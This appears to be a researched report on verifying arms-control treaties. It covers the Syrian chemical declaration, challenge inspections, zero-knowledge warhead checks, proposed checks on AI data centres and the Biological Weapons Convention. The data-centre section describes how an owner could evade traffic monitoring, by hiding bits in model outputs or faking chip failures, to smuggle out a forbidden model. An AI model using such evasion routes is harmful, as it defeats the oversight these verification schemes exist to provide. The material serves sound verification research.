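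If all 100 suspected sites belonged in Syria's declaration, it declared only about a fifth of its sites, but the true share is probably higher. By May 2026 the OPCW thought at least four of the places it had visited might have belonged in the declaration, but it was still investigating them. If one in five of the suspected sites belonged there, Syria declared a little over half of its sites. But inspectors first visited the places they considered important, so the early visits are a poor sample, and many findings are still under analysis. By weight, the declared share may be much larger than either figure, since the declaration covered 1,300 tonnes.

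Weight is a misleading measure here, however. The 25 surface-to-surface munitions are more than twice the minimum number of rockets fired at Ghouta. Harold Brown's double bind holds that any violation small enough to hide is too small to matter, but this fails if the victims are civilians without gas masks. To that extent, the Syrian case supports the critics' premise that a small effort can be dangerous.

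The Syrian case supports the critics' conclusion much less. Without the treaty, Assad would have had another 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 27 production facilities for the rest of the war. Nobody can know how many attacks he would have made with them, but his victims would very likely have been worse off. The violation also wasn't secret in the way the critics expect, because inspectors reported gaps in Syria's declaration years before the attacks on Ltamenah. But they didn't know where the weapons were, and the government wasn't willing to show them.

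Syria's new government is willing to cooperate but does not control everything. After a visit to the Aleppo area in January 2026, Syria reported that 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a location it had told the OPCW about, and the army opened an investigation. In March, threats forced the inspectors to leave for several weeks. Stocks that a state hides from inspectors can still exist after the state has lost control of them.

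### Demanding a challenge inspection

Under the convention, any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any place on another member's territory, including undeclared sites. Gade (2013), a retired Indian officer who led OPCW inspections for nearly a decade, calls these "challenge inspections" the most significant part of the treaty.

A government that suspects a violation should normally ask the other government for an explanation first, and wait up to ten days for a reply, but it may skip this step. It sends its inspection request to the OPCW's director-general and the 41-member Executive Council, naming the site as precisely as it can and giving the information behind its suspicion. The Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of all its members, or 31, vote within 12 hours to reject the request as frivolous, abusive or outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the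 accused may vote. Abstentions therefore help an inspection go ahead, whereas under the test-ban treaty, which requires 30 of 51 votes in favour, they count against it.

The rest of the timetable comes from the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*.

| Latest time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before the inspectors land | The accused state learns which site they want to see |
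| 12 hours after they land | The state starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 36 hours after they land | The inspectors reach the edge of the site and watch the exits themselves |
| 108 hours after they land | The state lets them in |
| 84 hours after they get in | They finish, unless the state agrees to more time |
| 72 hours after they return to base | They submit a preliminary report |
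| 20 days after the inspection | The state sees a draft of the final report |
| 30 days after the inspection | The inspectors submit the final report |

Much of the delay before entry comes from arguments over the site's boundary. The accused state may propose a larger boundary than the one in the request, and the two sides can negotiate for up to 72 hours at the site. Meanwhile the inspectors may take air, soil and wipe samples in a strip up to 50 metres wide outside the boundary. They may check departing lorries, but not people or private cars.

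Once inside, inspectors work under managed access, which lets the inspected state protect its secrets while they check the point at issue. The hosts may put papers away, cover equipment, switch off computers, and limit chemical analysis to whether a listed chemical or its breakdown product is present. They may also let the inspectors enter only some of the buildings, provided the inspectors choose which. If the evidence is in one of 20 buildings, five random choices have a 25 percent chance of including it. The hosts then have to make every reasonable effort to clear up doubts about the rest, perhaps by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look in from the doorway. They may not use secrecy to conceal a violation, although inspectors may find it hard to tell when the hosts are doing so.

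A state given 12 hours' notice of a challenge inspection could keep inspectors out for five days in total. Iraq needed only three days to remove its magnets from the camp where inspectors had found them. Watching the exits is meant to prevent this, but nobody has to record what leaves for the first 24 hours, and inspectors may have to rely on the state's own log until they reach the site. That is long enough to drive away some bombs or a box of documents, but probably not to dismantle a production line and clean the building well enough to defeat sampling. Challenge inspections should therefore be much better at exposing factories than at finding stored weapons, which are what Syria still had.

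### Why nobody has used it

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. One explanation is that the right to request one deters violations. A government that might have inspectors at any building within days would be foolish to cheat, so its rivals have no reason to request an inspection. The other explanation is that states are unwilling to accuse one another formally, in which case the right deters nobody.

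Either explanation could account for why the right to request a challenge inspection has gone unused, so the record has to be tested against a case where states did suspect a violation, such as Syria. Syria joined the treaty and kept prohibited weapons for more than 11 years, so the prospect of a challenge inspection didn't deter it. The right may have deterred other governments that had less to gain, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

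Syria doesn't quite fit the second explanation either. Other governments accused it openly for years, and the Executive Council formally demanded answers, but they would not name a building. Naming one may force a government to reveal what its spies know. If it picks the wrong place, or the Syrians empty the right one in time, Assad gets a report he can present as proof of innocence. The Council also reviews whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection, and may make it pay some of the cost. Besides, OPCW teams were already working on Syria's declaration and on alleged attacks, which gave other governments a less risky way to press for answers.

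Andersson Sundén and colleagues offer a more political explanation, that challenge inspections go unused when the violator has a great power as its patron. Syria fits because Russia protected Assad, but the chemical treaty's record can't establish the pattern, since violators without patrons have not faced a challenge inspection either. Russia also could not have stopped an inspection without 30 other votes on the treaty's Executive Council. Its protection would have mattered more afterwards, when it could veto any action by the UN Security Council, and a government that expects a veto has little reason to make an accusation.

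A paper for the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University proposes a way to trigger inspections under a future treaty on artificial intelligence without any government having to make an accusation. A worldwide network would collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, and an anomaly in the computing data would automatically trigger an inspection. The paper draws on a database of 99 verification arrangements in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015, which shows that international inspectorates used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other.

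A trigger that made inspections more likely could deter cheating with much smaller penalties. If inspectors would find a hidden programme 80 percent of the time, but have only a 5 percent chance of being sent, the chance of discovery is 4 percent. A cheat who weighs gains against losses would then hold back only if the penalty were more than 24 times the gain. If a trigger raised the chance of an inspection to 50 percent, the chance of discovery would be 40 percent, and a penalty of more than one and a half times the gain would be enough.

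Governments would still have to agree on what counts as an anomaly, but they could do so before any of them was accused. False alarms are a bigger difficulty. If 1,000 data centres sent in figures every month and one report in 100 raised a false alarm, inspectors would make 120 pointless visits a year. A less sensitive trigger would reduce that number but make cheating easier to hide.

The IAEA can demand a special inspection without an accusation from any state, but it has hardly ever done so. International officials may fear a crisis as much as foreign ministries do, so an automatic trigger for inspections would overcome this reluctance only if nobody could quietly overrule it. The trigger would also need something to measure, such as the large amount of electricity that a big computing centre uses. A remote network could not detect 79 munitions in a Syrian store, because they give off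 no signal it could pick up.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues think AI is harder to police than chemical weapons because sarin has no civilian use, while the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. This contrast holds for Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the rest of the convention covers chemicals with civilian uses. It bans using them for weapons and sets limits and reporting requirements based on quantity.

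### Keeping defensive research legal

The convention also allows members to develop, make and trade means of protection against chemical weapons, such as gas masks, detectors and antidotes. This addresses critics' fear that a ban will stop responsible people from building defences. Members promise to share protective equipment and knowledge, and a member under attack or threat can ask the others for help. In legal terms, the ban should leave its members better defended than they would be alone.

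Testing a mask or an antidote may require the real poison. The convention therefore lets each state hold up to one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals, and acquire up to one tonne a year, for research, medical, pharmaceutical and protective purposes combined. Most production has to take place in a single small plant, where no reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres, the larger vessels together may hold no more than 500, and the equipment may not run continuously. These limits make it slow to turn a defensive plant into an arsenal, and inspectors visit to check the plant's output. One further site may make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective work.

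The one-tonne limit is generous. If all 193 members held a full tonne, they would have 193 tonnes of the most dangerous chemicals between them. That is 0.27 percent of the stockpiles that states declared and destroyed, or about 27 times the 0.01 percent that alarmed Merkle. The limit at the second protective site is only 10 kilograms, which suggests that much defensive work needs far less than a tonne.

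The limits also do little to control what chemists learn. Chemists who make a nerve agent to test antidotes learn how to make it, and inspectors can measure the quantity but can't stop them from using that skill elsewhere. States have to report on their protective programmes every year, which makes the work more visible but doesn't prove its purpose. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for medical or other research, but not for protective purposes, don't have to declare them. This exemption is sensible for medicine, but 100 grams of some of these chemicals could kill many people.

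New poisons are another gap in verification. The ban covers any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, but declarations and much of the sampling depend on the schedules, the treaty's lists of chemicals. The type of nerve agent used in the 2018 Salisbury poisoning was not listed until the following year. States have good reason to study such substances defensively before an enemy uses them, but a state planning to use them would do much of the same work.

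Allowing research doesn't guarantee that defences reach the people who need them. Armies have had masks and protective suits for a century, and the treaty didn't take them away, but the people of Ghouta had hardly any.

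## Formal verification and proofs that protect secrets

Inspections can endanger a state even when it is keeping its promises, because someone who searches a military base for banned weapons also learns how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that this is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their arms. Managed access lets hosts cover equipment and put papers away, which reduces the danger but also limits what inspectors can find. Some researchers are therefore trying to design checks that prove one claim about a warhead or a computer and reveal nothing else.

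### Why honest states refuse inspections

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state can arm in secret and another can monitor it. For a deal to work, the monitoring must detect cheating well enough to deter the first state from trying it. But it must not reveal so much that the second state would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the deal.

Suppose that a secret weapons project has a 10 percent chance of succeeding each year. Success would be worth 30 units to the cheat, a year's work costs 0.5, and the cheat would lose benefits worth 5 if the deal collapsed. Ignoring discounting of future gains, a year of cheating is worth 10 percent of 30, minus 0.5, or 2.5. To deter it, the chance of losing the 5 has to be at least 50 percent. In the model a successful project becomes obvious to everyone, which provides 10 of those 50 percentage points. To provide the other 40, inspectors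 have to detect about 44 percent of the projects that have not yet succeeded. If the most intrusive inspections the state can safely allow would detect only 30 percent, there is no deal, even though both sides would gain from one.

In the model, the two states can always reach a deal when monitoring reveals nothing else of military value. However tempting it is to cheat, they can increase the monitoring until it is good enough. This result is optimistic because it assumes that both governments want to bargain. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that adversaries have to be open to a deal in principle before the problem of secrecy matters.

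Coe and Vaynman's main example is Iraq, which had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. They argue that Saddam Hussein feared the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow him. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France refused to limit its arms without inspections because it feared Germany. The great powers did limit battleships, which spies could count from outside the shipyards. The arms races in these cases and the Cold War account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but this doesn't show that fear of inspections caused all of that spending.

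The danger also depends on the technology. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) classified 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell them from civilian versions and how widely armed forces and industry use them.

| | Easy to tell from civilian versions | Hard to tell from civilian versions |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow use** | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Production of nuclear material: states accept intrusive inspections |
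| **Wide use** | Warships and aircraft: states rely on intelligence or restricted inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and anti-satellite weapons: almost no agreements |

Nuclear plants are hard to judge from outside, but an inspector with full access to one learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft. West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear technology, but they raised no wider military objection. Anti-satellite weapons were harder to limit. American officials thought a ban would need on-site inspection, but they wouldn't let Soviet inspectors near satellites that also did many other jobs.

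Vaynman and Volpe expect artificial intelligence to fall into the same category as drones and cyber weapons, because telling a military system from a civilian one may require access to its inner workings. They suggest that governments regulate how people use such technologies instead of who has them, and accept that a response would come only after the damage. This approach would help little against a technology that could do irreparable harm the first time someone used it.

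Their classification involves some judgment. They count chemical technology as narrow because chemical weapons had a narrow military role, although the chemical industry is one of the most important in the civilian economy. Companies pressed for limits on inspection to protect trade secrets, but the Chemical Weapons Convention still provides for inspections. Heavy civilian use is therefore an obstacle to inspection that negotiators have sometimes overcome.

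### What a formal proof covers

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a design or program meets a stated specification. The specification is an exact statement of what the system must do, and the model is a mathematical description of the system. The proof shows that

assumptions + model ⇒ specification,

which means that the model meets the specification in every case the assumptions allow. Treaty verification is different, because inspectors gather evidence about the world, while a formal proof is about a model.

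Suppose a box adds the readings a and b from two radiation detectors and compares the total with 200. The specification is that a green light turns on exactly when a + b ≥ 200. If the model treats the readings as ordinary whole numbers, the proof takes one line. But if the real box stores each number in eight bits, it can count only to 255 before starting again at zero. Readings of 150 and 120 add up to 270, which the box stores as 14, so the light stays off. The proof is valid, but the model omits a limit of the hardware. Engineers could model the eight-bit arithmetic, or add the assumption that a + b never exceeds 255 and find some other way to guarantee it.

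Even the corrected proof would not rule out somebody holding a radioactive source next to a detector or loading a different program into the box. Something other than a warhead might also produce 200 counts. The specification doesn't mention secrecy, so a box that broadcast a and b by radio would still satisfy it. A specification for secrecy could require that if any two objects get the same light, all the box's other outputs are the same too, including how long it takes to answer. A proof of this would still cover only the outputs that somebody had thought to include in the model.

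Proofs are most useful when there are too many cases to test. Two eight-bit readings have 65,536 possible combinations, which a computer can try in an instant. Two 32-bit readings have about 18 billion billion, and testing them all at a billion per second would take 585 years.

### Information barriers

The box in this example is a simple information barrier. The missile treaties never required anyone to confirm that an object was a real warhead, but a treaty on dismantling warheads would, because otherwise a state could hand over dummies and keep the weapons. The radiation from a warhead reveals secrets of its design, so the barrier measures the radiation, analyses it automatically and shows the inspector only whether the object passed.

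Some information barriers check an object for general attributes, such as a plutonium mass above a set threshold. Others compare the object with a template, which is a measurement of a reference warhead. The template method is harder to cheat, because a lump of plutonium might have the right attributes without being a weapon.

Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a secret if the inspector can ask repeatedly. An inspector who could change the mass threshold before each measurement could use ten answers to narrow the mass to one of 1,024 ranges. The parties therefore have to fix the thresholds in advance.

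Getting both sides to trust the box is harder. The host fears that the box will store or transmit secrets, while the inspector fears that the host has rigged it to give a passing result. Once the box has measured a warhead, the host can't let the inspector take it apart, because it might still contain the measurement.

One remedy is for the two sides to design the box together and build several identical copies. The inspector picks one at random for the measurement and takes the others home to dismantle. If the host has rigged one box in ten, the inspector has only a 10 percent chance of using it on the warhead and a 90 percent chance of taking it home. Rigging all ten would give the inspector nine rigged boxes as evidence. This works only if the inspector's experts can recognise a rigged box. Simple parts help, since a 1970s processor with a few thousand transistors is much easier to examine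 than a modern one with billions.

Formal methods can help with the software. If the program is public, each side can use its own computers to check a proof that the program displays only yes or no. Both sides still have to confirm that the box runs this program and that its processor works as designed. Britain and Norway have jointly built a prototype information barrier. But Philippe, Goldston and colleagues wrote in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) that barriers both sides could trust had so far proved difficult to make, because electronics are open to tampering and snooping.

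### Checking a warhead without measuring it

Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014), in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, proposed a way to check warheads without ever recording the secret. They borrowed the idea from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof shows that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

Glaser and Goldston (2015), in a talk also called *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, illustrated a zero-knowledge proof with marbles. Peggy wants to prove to Victor that two cups hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number. If each cup holds 40, she secretly puts 60 marbles in each of two buckets, and Victor chooses which cup to empty into which bucket. He finds 100 in both, as she told him he would, so he learns only that the cups match. If the cups held 40 and 30, Peggy could try to cheat by putting 60 in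 one bucket and 70 in the other, but Victor would have an even chance of pairing them against her plan and finding 110 and 90. After five rounds, she would have about a 3 percent chance of escaping detection.

In the warhead version, the buckets are detectors, which are tubes of gel containing tiny droplets that can turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. They have no electronics to hack. A neutron beam passes through the warhead and reaches a row or grid of these tubes. Denser parts of the warhead stop more neutrons, so without any precaution the bubbles would form a picture of the design. The host prevents this by exposing each detector to neutrons beforehand, so that

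preload + expected count = agreed total.

The agreed total is the number of bubbles the detector would show with nothing in the beam. Suppose it is 1,000. If the host expects 400 new bubbles behind a dense part of the warhead, it preloads that detector with 600, and if it expects 700 behind a thinner part, it preloads 300. A genuine warhead then brings every detector to about 1,000. If a fake lets through enough neutrons to make 500 bubbles behind the dense part, that detector shows 1,100. The standard deviation from random scatter is the square root of 1,000, or about 32, so this one detector is about three standard deviations too high.

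The scatter could also reveal the secret. If the host put exactly 600 bubbles in a detector every time, only the other 400 would vary, with a standard deviation of 20. An inspector who saw enough results could calculate the 400 from the 20. The host therefore has to vary the preload at random too, so that the total always has a standard deviation of about 32.

This shows only that an object matches the reference warhead, so the reference has to be real. The inspector picks it at random from a deployment site, where a state that relies on its missiles is unlikely to keep dummies. The inspector also decides which set of preloaded detectors to use on which object, as Victor did with the buckets. Philippe and colleagues calculate the odds for a host that presents nine fakes with one genuine reference and preloads nine detector sets to suit the fakes. The inspector has a one in ten chance of using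 the only set that suits the reference on it. If a mismatch goes unnoticed one time in ten, the host's chance of escaping detection is at most 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19 percent. Three rounds would reduce it to 0.7 percent.

The method protects only honest hosts. If the object is a fake, or the preload doesn't match, the result is no longer featureless and may reveal part of the design, which gives the host another reason not to cheat. An honest host could also lose secrets by accident, for instance if the warhead was slightly misaligned. Glaser and Goldston suggest photographing the detectors without developing the film. The host then checks the detectors in private and releases them if they show nothing unexpected. The inspector can develop the film to check that the host changed nothing in the meantime.

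In an early computer simulation, described in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier* (2013), Glaser, Barak and Goldston tested a fake object with lead rings in place of the genuine tungsten ones. They set the test to reject 5 percent of genuine objects, which inspectors would then test again. With 60 to 65 detectors, the test passed fewer than 1 percent of the fakes.

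Philippe and colleagues then tried the method on aluminium and steel cubes, with seven detectors and an agreed total of about 1,200 bubbles. The genuine arrangement gave a featureless result, and three of the four fakes they tested were unmistakable. In the fourth, an aluminium cube replaced a steel one, and a genuine object would have given a result at least as odd 1.3 percent of the time. This fake would have failed a test that rejects 5 percent of genuine objects but passed one that rejects 1 percent. The experiment used one beam energy, one viewing direction and no nuclear material.

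Fast-neutron measurements also distinguish poorly between some isotopes, so a cheat might replace weapons-grade uranium with a less useful kind. In *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017), a group at MIT fired high-energy photons at stand-ins for real and fake warheads. Each isotope absorbs and re-emits photons at particular energies, which let the group distinguish the objects with high confidence in a realistic time. Engel and Danagoulian (2019), in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, demonstrated a neutron method that responds to both isotopes and shape and physically hides the sensitive data. These experiments show that the methods work on stand-ins, but not yet that a nuclear power would let a rival use them on its warheads.

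### Checking what a data centre computed

The owner of an AI data centre may want to prove that it hasn't trained a forbidden model, but its data, programs and permitted models are valuable secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes ways to check computing on thousands of AI chips over several months. It concludes that states could eventually come to trust such checks, but that many of the technologies don't exist yet or haven't faced a serious attack.

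The chips themselves could keep records. In a method called attestation, the manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip, which the chip uses to sign a record of the program it has loaded. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the record came from that chip and that nobody has altered it. Some chips already have such features for ordinary cybersecurity. But Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that existing AI chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. A state that extracted a chip's key could forge its records. A state might also distrust a chip its rival designed, much as it would distrust a rival's information barrier.

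Another check is to rerun samples of a declared training run. The developer saves the model at regular intervals, together with the code and data it used in between. A verifier later picks some intervals at random and repeats the computation in a data centre that both sides trust. If rerunning an interval from one saved version produces the next, that part of the record is true. The sampling arithmetic is the same as it was for containers of plutonium. If a developer has falsified 100 of 1,000 intervals, checking 29 gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one and takes about 3 percent of the original run's computation. If it has falsified only ten, the verifier has to check about 26 percent of all intervals for the same chance. Rerunning is therefore best at exposing large deceptions, such as recording a permitted job while most of the chips train something else.

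The verifier also has to account for the whole data centre. A data centre with 10,000 chips provides 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If confirmed jobs used 6.9 million of them, the remaining 300,000 matter only if they would be enough for a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest using power meters and other sensors to check the total. Nobody has yet built a data centre that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call a tall order.

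In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, published at Oxford in April 2026, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues propose recording the traffic instead, using a device on every data cable between a data centre and the outside world. The device computes a hash of the traffic, which is a short string of digits that changes completely if anyone alters the data. Recovering the data from a good hash is practically impossible, and so is finding other data with the same hash. The inspectors receive only the hashes, while the owner keeps the data. Later the inspectors choose some hashes and ask the owner to send the matching data to a secure facility, which checks the data against the hashes and reruns the computation. Like the undeveloped film in a warhead inspection, the hashes are commitments, meaning that the owner has to settle on its records before it knows which ones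 the inspectors will want.

The device does not require both sides to trust any single processor. Optical splitters send each side a copy of the light in the cable, so the owner can confirm that only hashes go to the inspectors, and the inspectors can check that the owner has not tampered with the hashes. When the device needs a random number, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two. The result is unpredictable as long as at least one side chose at random.

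The device would also scrub unused parts of the traffic and send it on a fixed schedule, so that the owner can't hide messages in the unused parts or the timing. A chatbot's answers are harder to scrub. Computers round off numbers, and a slightly different order of operations can change the result, so inspectors have to accept small mismatches when they rerun a computation. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an owner could hide about 0.1 bits in each token, the fragment of text that a model produces at one step. At that rate, a centre with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could smuggle out 40 million bits a second, enough to send out a forbidden one-terabyte model in less than three days. This worst case assumes that the centre runs at full capacity and the owner controls every answer. The owner could send only about 1,000 bits a day by pretending that chips had failed.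 The estimate for answers should fall as developers make their computations exactly repeatable, which some have begun to do.

Nobody had built this device when the paper appeared. A software simulation handled about 39 million bits a second, while a typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. Cankaya and colleagues think faster hardware is feasible because engineers already use most of the components elsewhere. They think a demonstration would cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months.

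Scher and Thiergart also discuss a cruder method that needs no access to the code. Inspectors could require a data centre to divide its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between them. The slow connections could carry answers to users but not the much larger flow of data needed to train a big model across groups. Inspectors would have to watch the cables, and better methods of training over slow connections could weaken the limit.

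### Better analysis and leftover clues

Daley's argument about the cycle of suspicion applies to these designs too. Daley gives examples of records that look harmless but might inform an analyst: a series of attestations could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and patterns of chip failures could reveal how reliable a country's computers are. Even a narrow report, combined with satellite images and data on hiring and electricity use, might help a rival estimate when the next model will be ready. The rival can also store the records and analyse them years later with better AI, which makes disclosing them now riskier.

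This is a stronger objection to detailed logs than to yes-or-no answers. Twelve such answers a year contain at most 12 bits of information, and even the best software can't extract more from them. An analyst could learn more only from the circumstances, such as the date of a declaration or the number of hashes a data centre sends on a busy day. Daley wants designers to measure this leakage and let the inspected side see what the inspectors collected and kept. He points to recent work that reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but notes that it doesn't show that a whole system could resist a hostile state.

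### Objects that nobody declared

Like nuclear accounting, these methods start with a declared object, so they don't detect undeclared ones. Glaser and Goldston distinguish between whether a declaration is correct and whether it is complete. Their method doesn't address hidden warheads, though they call such warheads very important. Cankaya and colleagues also leave undeclared computers out of their design.

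If a state declares 100 warheads and all of them pass inspection, the results are the same whether it has hidden ten others or none. To prove that no others exist, inspectors would need a complete and accurate model of the country, which nobody has.

For this reason, a zero-knowledge test would not have solved Iraq's problem after 1996. Iraq had no weapon to put in front of a detector, and inspectors could look for one only by searching the buildings Saddam Hussein wanted to keep them out of.

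Checks on declared objects make hiding harder in one respect. A state that can't pass off dummies as warheads can't build up a secret stock by pretending to dismantle its weapons. Likewise, a company that can't misuse a declared data centre needs a hidden one to cheat, with its own chips, electricity and staff. Finding hidden data centres depends partly on tracking the chips, but Baker and colleagues also recommend whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence, none of which requires the cheat to declare anything.

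## The biological weapons ban, which has no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention is the best evidence that critics of partial bans have. Jacobstein cited it alongside his 99.99 percent figure, and Reynolds and Kopel used it to argue that bans make cheating tempting. The Soviet Union helped draft the treaty, joined it, and then ran the largest germ-weapons programme in history until the early 1990s.

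### What the treaty forbids

The treaty's members promise never to develop, make, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological weapons, to destroy any they have or convert them to peaceful use, and not to help anyone else get them. A germ or toxin counts as a weapon when its type or quantity has no protective or other peaceful justification. A laboratory may therefore grow anthrax to test a vaccine, and the treaty sets no upper limit like the chemical treaty's one tonne. It doesn't mention research. The critics' fourth premise fails here because responsible people can keep building defences, but a cheat can use the same permission to disguise weapons work.

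Even an honest state can come close to violating the ban. In September 2001 The New York Times reported that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet to learn how well it worked. American officials called the project defensive, but they would probably have been less willing to accept that explanation from Russia.

A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can consult that member or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. No international organisation carries out the treaty, whereas the chemical weapons treaty has about 100 inspectors. A support unit in Geneva handles the paperwork, and in 2022 the members agreed to enlarge it from three people to four, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025).

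The negotiators left out inspections partly because the Soviet Union opposed them and partly because Western governments thought little was at stake. The United States had given up its own germ weapons in 1969. It had nuclear weapons to deter attacks, and its generals considered germs unreliable in battle. Inspection would also have been hard because, as Daley notes, the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents.

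The treaty has 189 members, and CBW Events, which reports on its meetings, counts eight states that have not joined. Those eight are about 4 percent of the total, or 400 times Merkle's 0.01 percent. But the worst known violator was a member, so the number of states outside the treaty is a poor measure of how much forbidden work went on.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union had had a germ weapons programme since the late 1920s. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Leitenberg and Zilinskas, 2012) describes a second generation that began around the time of the treaty and drew on the new science of genetic engineering. The treaty opened for signature in April 1972. The Soviet leadership approved the expansion the following year and soon created Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made vaccines and medicines. When the treaty took effect in March 1975, the programme was growing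 quickly.

Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy head, later estimated that about 60,000 people worked on germ weapons at the programme's height in the late 1980s. This is one insider's figure, but even half as many would exceed the workforce of Iraq's nuclear programme. The army had its own laboratories, and several factories were ready to make agents by the tonne if war came.

In April 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States asked for an explanation in 1980 and did not believe the answer, but some Western scientists found it plausible, including Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had campaigned for the ban. In 1992 Meselson was able to take a team to the city. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson and colleagues, 1994) showed that most of the victims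 had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant, and that animals had died further along the same line. President Boris Yeltsin had by then admitted that the military was responsible.

The team estimated that the plant had released less than a gram of spores. This case is the strongest support for the critics' third premise, because it suggests that a tiny amount of material can kill dozens of people by accident. But the spores came from a military production plant with decades of experience, so making them took substantial effort.

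The outbreak raised suspicions, but the programme's size emerged only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989, about 16 years after the expansion began. If the programme had employed 30,000 people on average, and each had the one in 100,000 yearly chance of talking assumed for Iraq, it would have had less than a 1 percent chance of staying hidden that long. Soviet workers must have been much less likely than that to talk, or to reach anyone who would listen.

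Britain and the United States protested privately, and in January 1991 the Soviet government let a joint team visit four Biopreparat sites. Alibek, who helped to prepare for the visit and defected in 1992, describes moving equipment and coaching staff. The visitors still saw test chambers and production capacity that made little sense for civilian work, and one scientist accidentally revealed that his institute was studying smallpox. They left convinced that the programme was offensive but without proof that would have persuaded anyone else.

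In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to open sites to one another. Teams went to several civilian plants in Russia in 1993 and 1994, and Russians visited sites in the West, including some owned by the drug company Pfizer. The Russian army would not open its laboratories. American companies disliked exposing their secrets, the governments could not agree on rules for military sites, and the visits stopped. Since 2021 the State Department has said in its compliance reports that Russia still has an offensive programme. Russia denies this, and the ban has no inspectors to check.

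### Did the treaty make things worse?

The Soviet Union kept its germ-weapons work secret long before the 1972 ban, so the ban did not drive it underground. It is harder to say whether the ban made the work grow. Reynolds and Kopel argued that it did, because a Soviet programme became more valuable once the United States was likely to have none.

The dates fit another theory equally well. Scientists first learned to splice genes in the early 1970s. Soviet biology had fallen far behind after decades of political interference, and leading biologists, above all Yuri Ovchinnikov of the Academy of Sciences, persuaded the leadership that modern genetics had military uses. Weapons money helped them rebuild their field, and they would have had the same motive to seek it without a treaty.

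Alibek writes that he and his Soviet colleagues assumed the Americans were also cheating, and that he changed his mind only when he toured American sites in December 1991. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former American diplomat, has suggested that false documents the FBI fed to Soviet intelligence encouraged this belief. If Soviet officials thought they were in a race rather than exploiting a monopoly, inspections in the United States might have weakened their case for continuing. But the leaders who approved the expansion may not have shared Alibek's mistaken belief.

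On this evidence, the treaty probably failed to stop a Soviet expansion that would have happened anyway, though it may have made that expansion larger. That failure counts against the ban, but to prove that it was worse than no ban, critics would have to show that the Soviet Union would have limited its program if germ weapons had stayed legal.

The treaty's defenders also have trouble showing what would have happened without it. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) credits the treaty with a major part in keeping biological weapons from becoming as widespread as many people feared. That may be right, but the United States gave up its biological weapons before the treaty existed, and other armies may have avoided them for the same military reasons.

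### Annual reports instead of inspections

In 1986 the members agreed to send one another yearly reports, known as confidence-building measures. The reports, due each April 15, now cover research laboratories, biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks of disease, publications, national laws, past weapons programmes and vaccine factories. Members disagree about whether they have to send them, because the agreement is political and not legally binding.

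In every year before 2021, fewer than half the members reported, according to *BWC confidence-building measures*, for which Shearer, Potter and colleagues interviewed 53 diplomats and other experts. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) records that 106 members reported in 2023. In 2024, 113 did, still only about 60 percent of the membership. By September 12, 2025, 108 had already reported that year.

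Of the 104 reports that Shearer and colleagues counted for 2023, only 31 were public. All members can see the rest, but nobody has the job of analysing them, and it is unclear how much governments do. A state can also tick a box marked "nothing to declare". CBW Events notes that most people in the field agree the reports contain too little information to show whether a state is complying.

Declarations can also be false. The Soviet Union took part from the first exchange in 1987 and listed a number of its laboratories, but it presented their work as peaceful or defensive while Biopreparat was near its peak. Judged by participation alone, it would have looked like a good member. Russia's 1992 report admitted to an offensive programme, but Britain and the United States considered the account badly incomplete. The United States has complained in its compliance reports that later Russian reports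 have never documented what happened to the old weapons.

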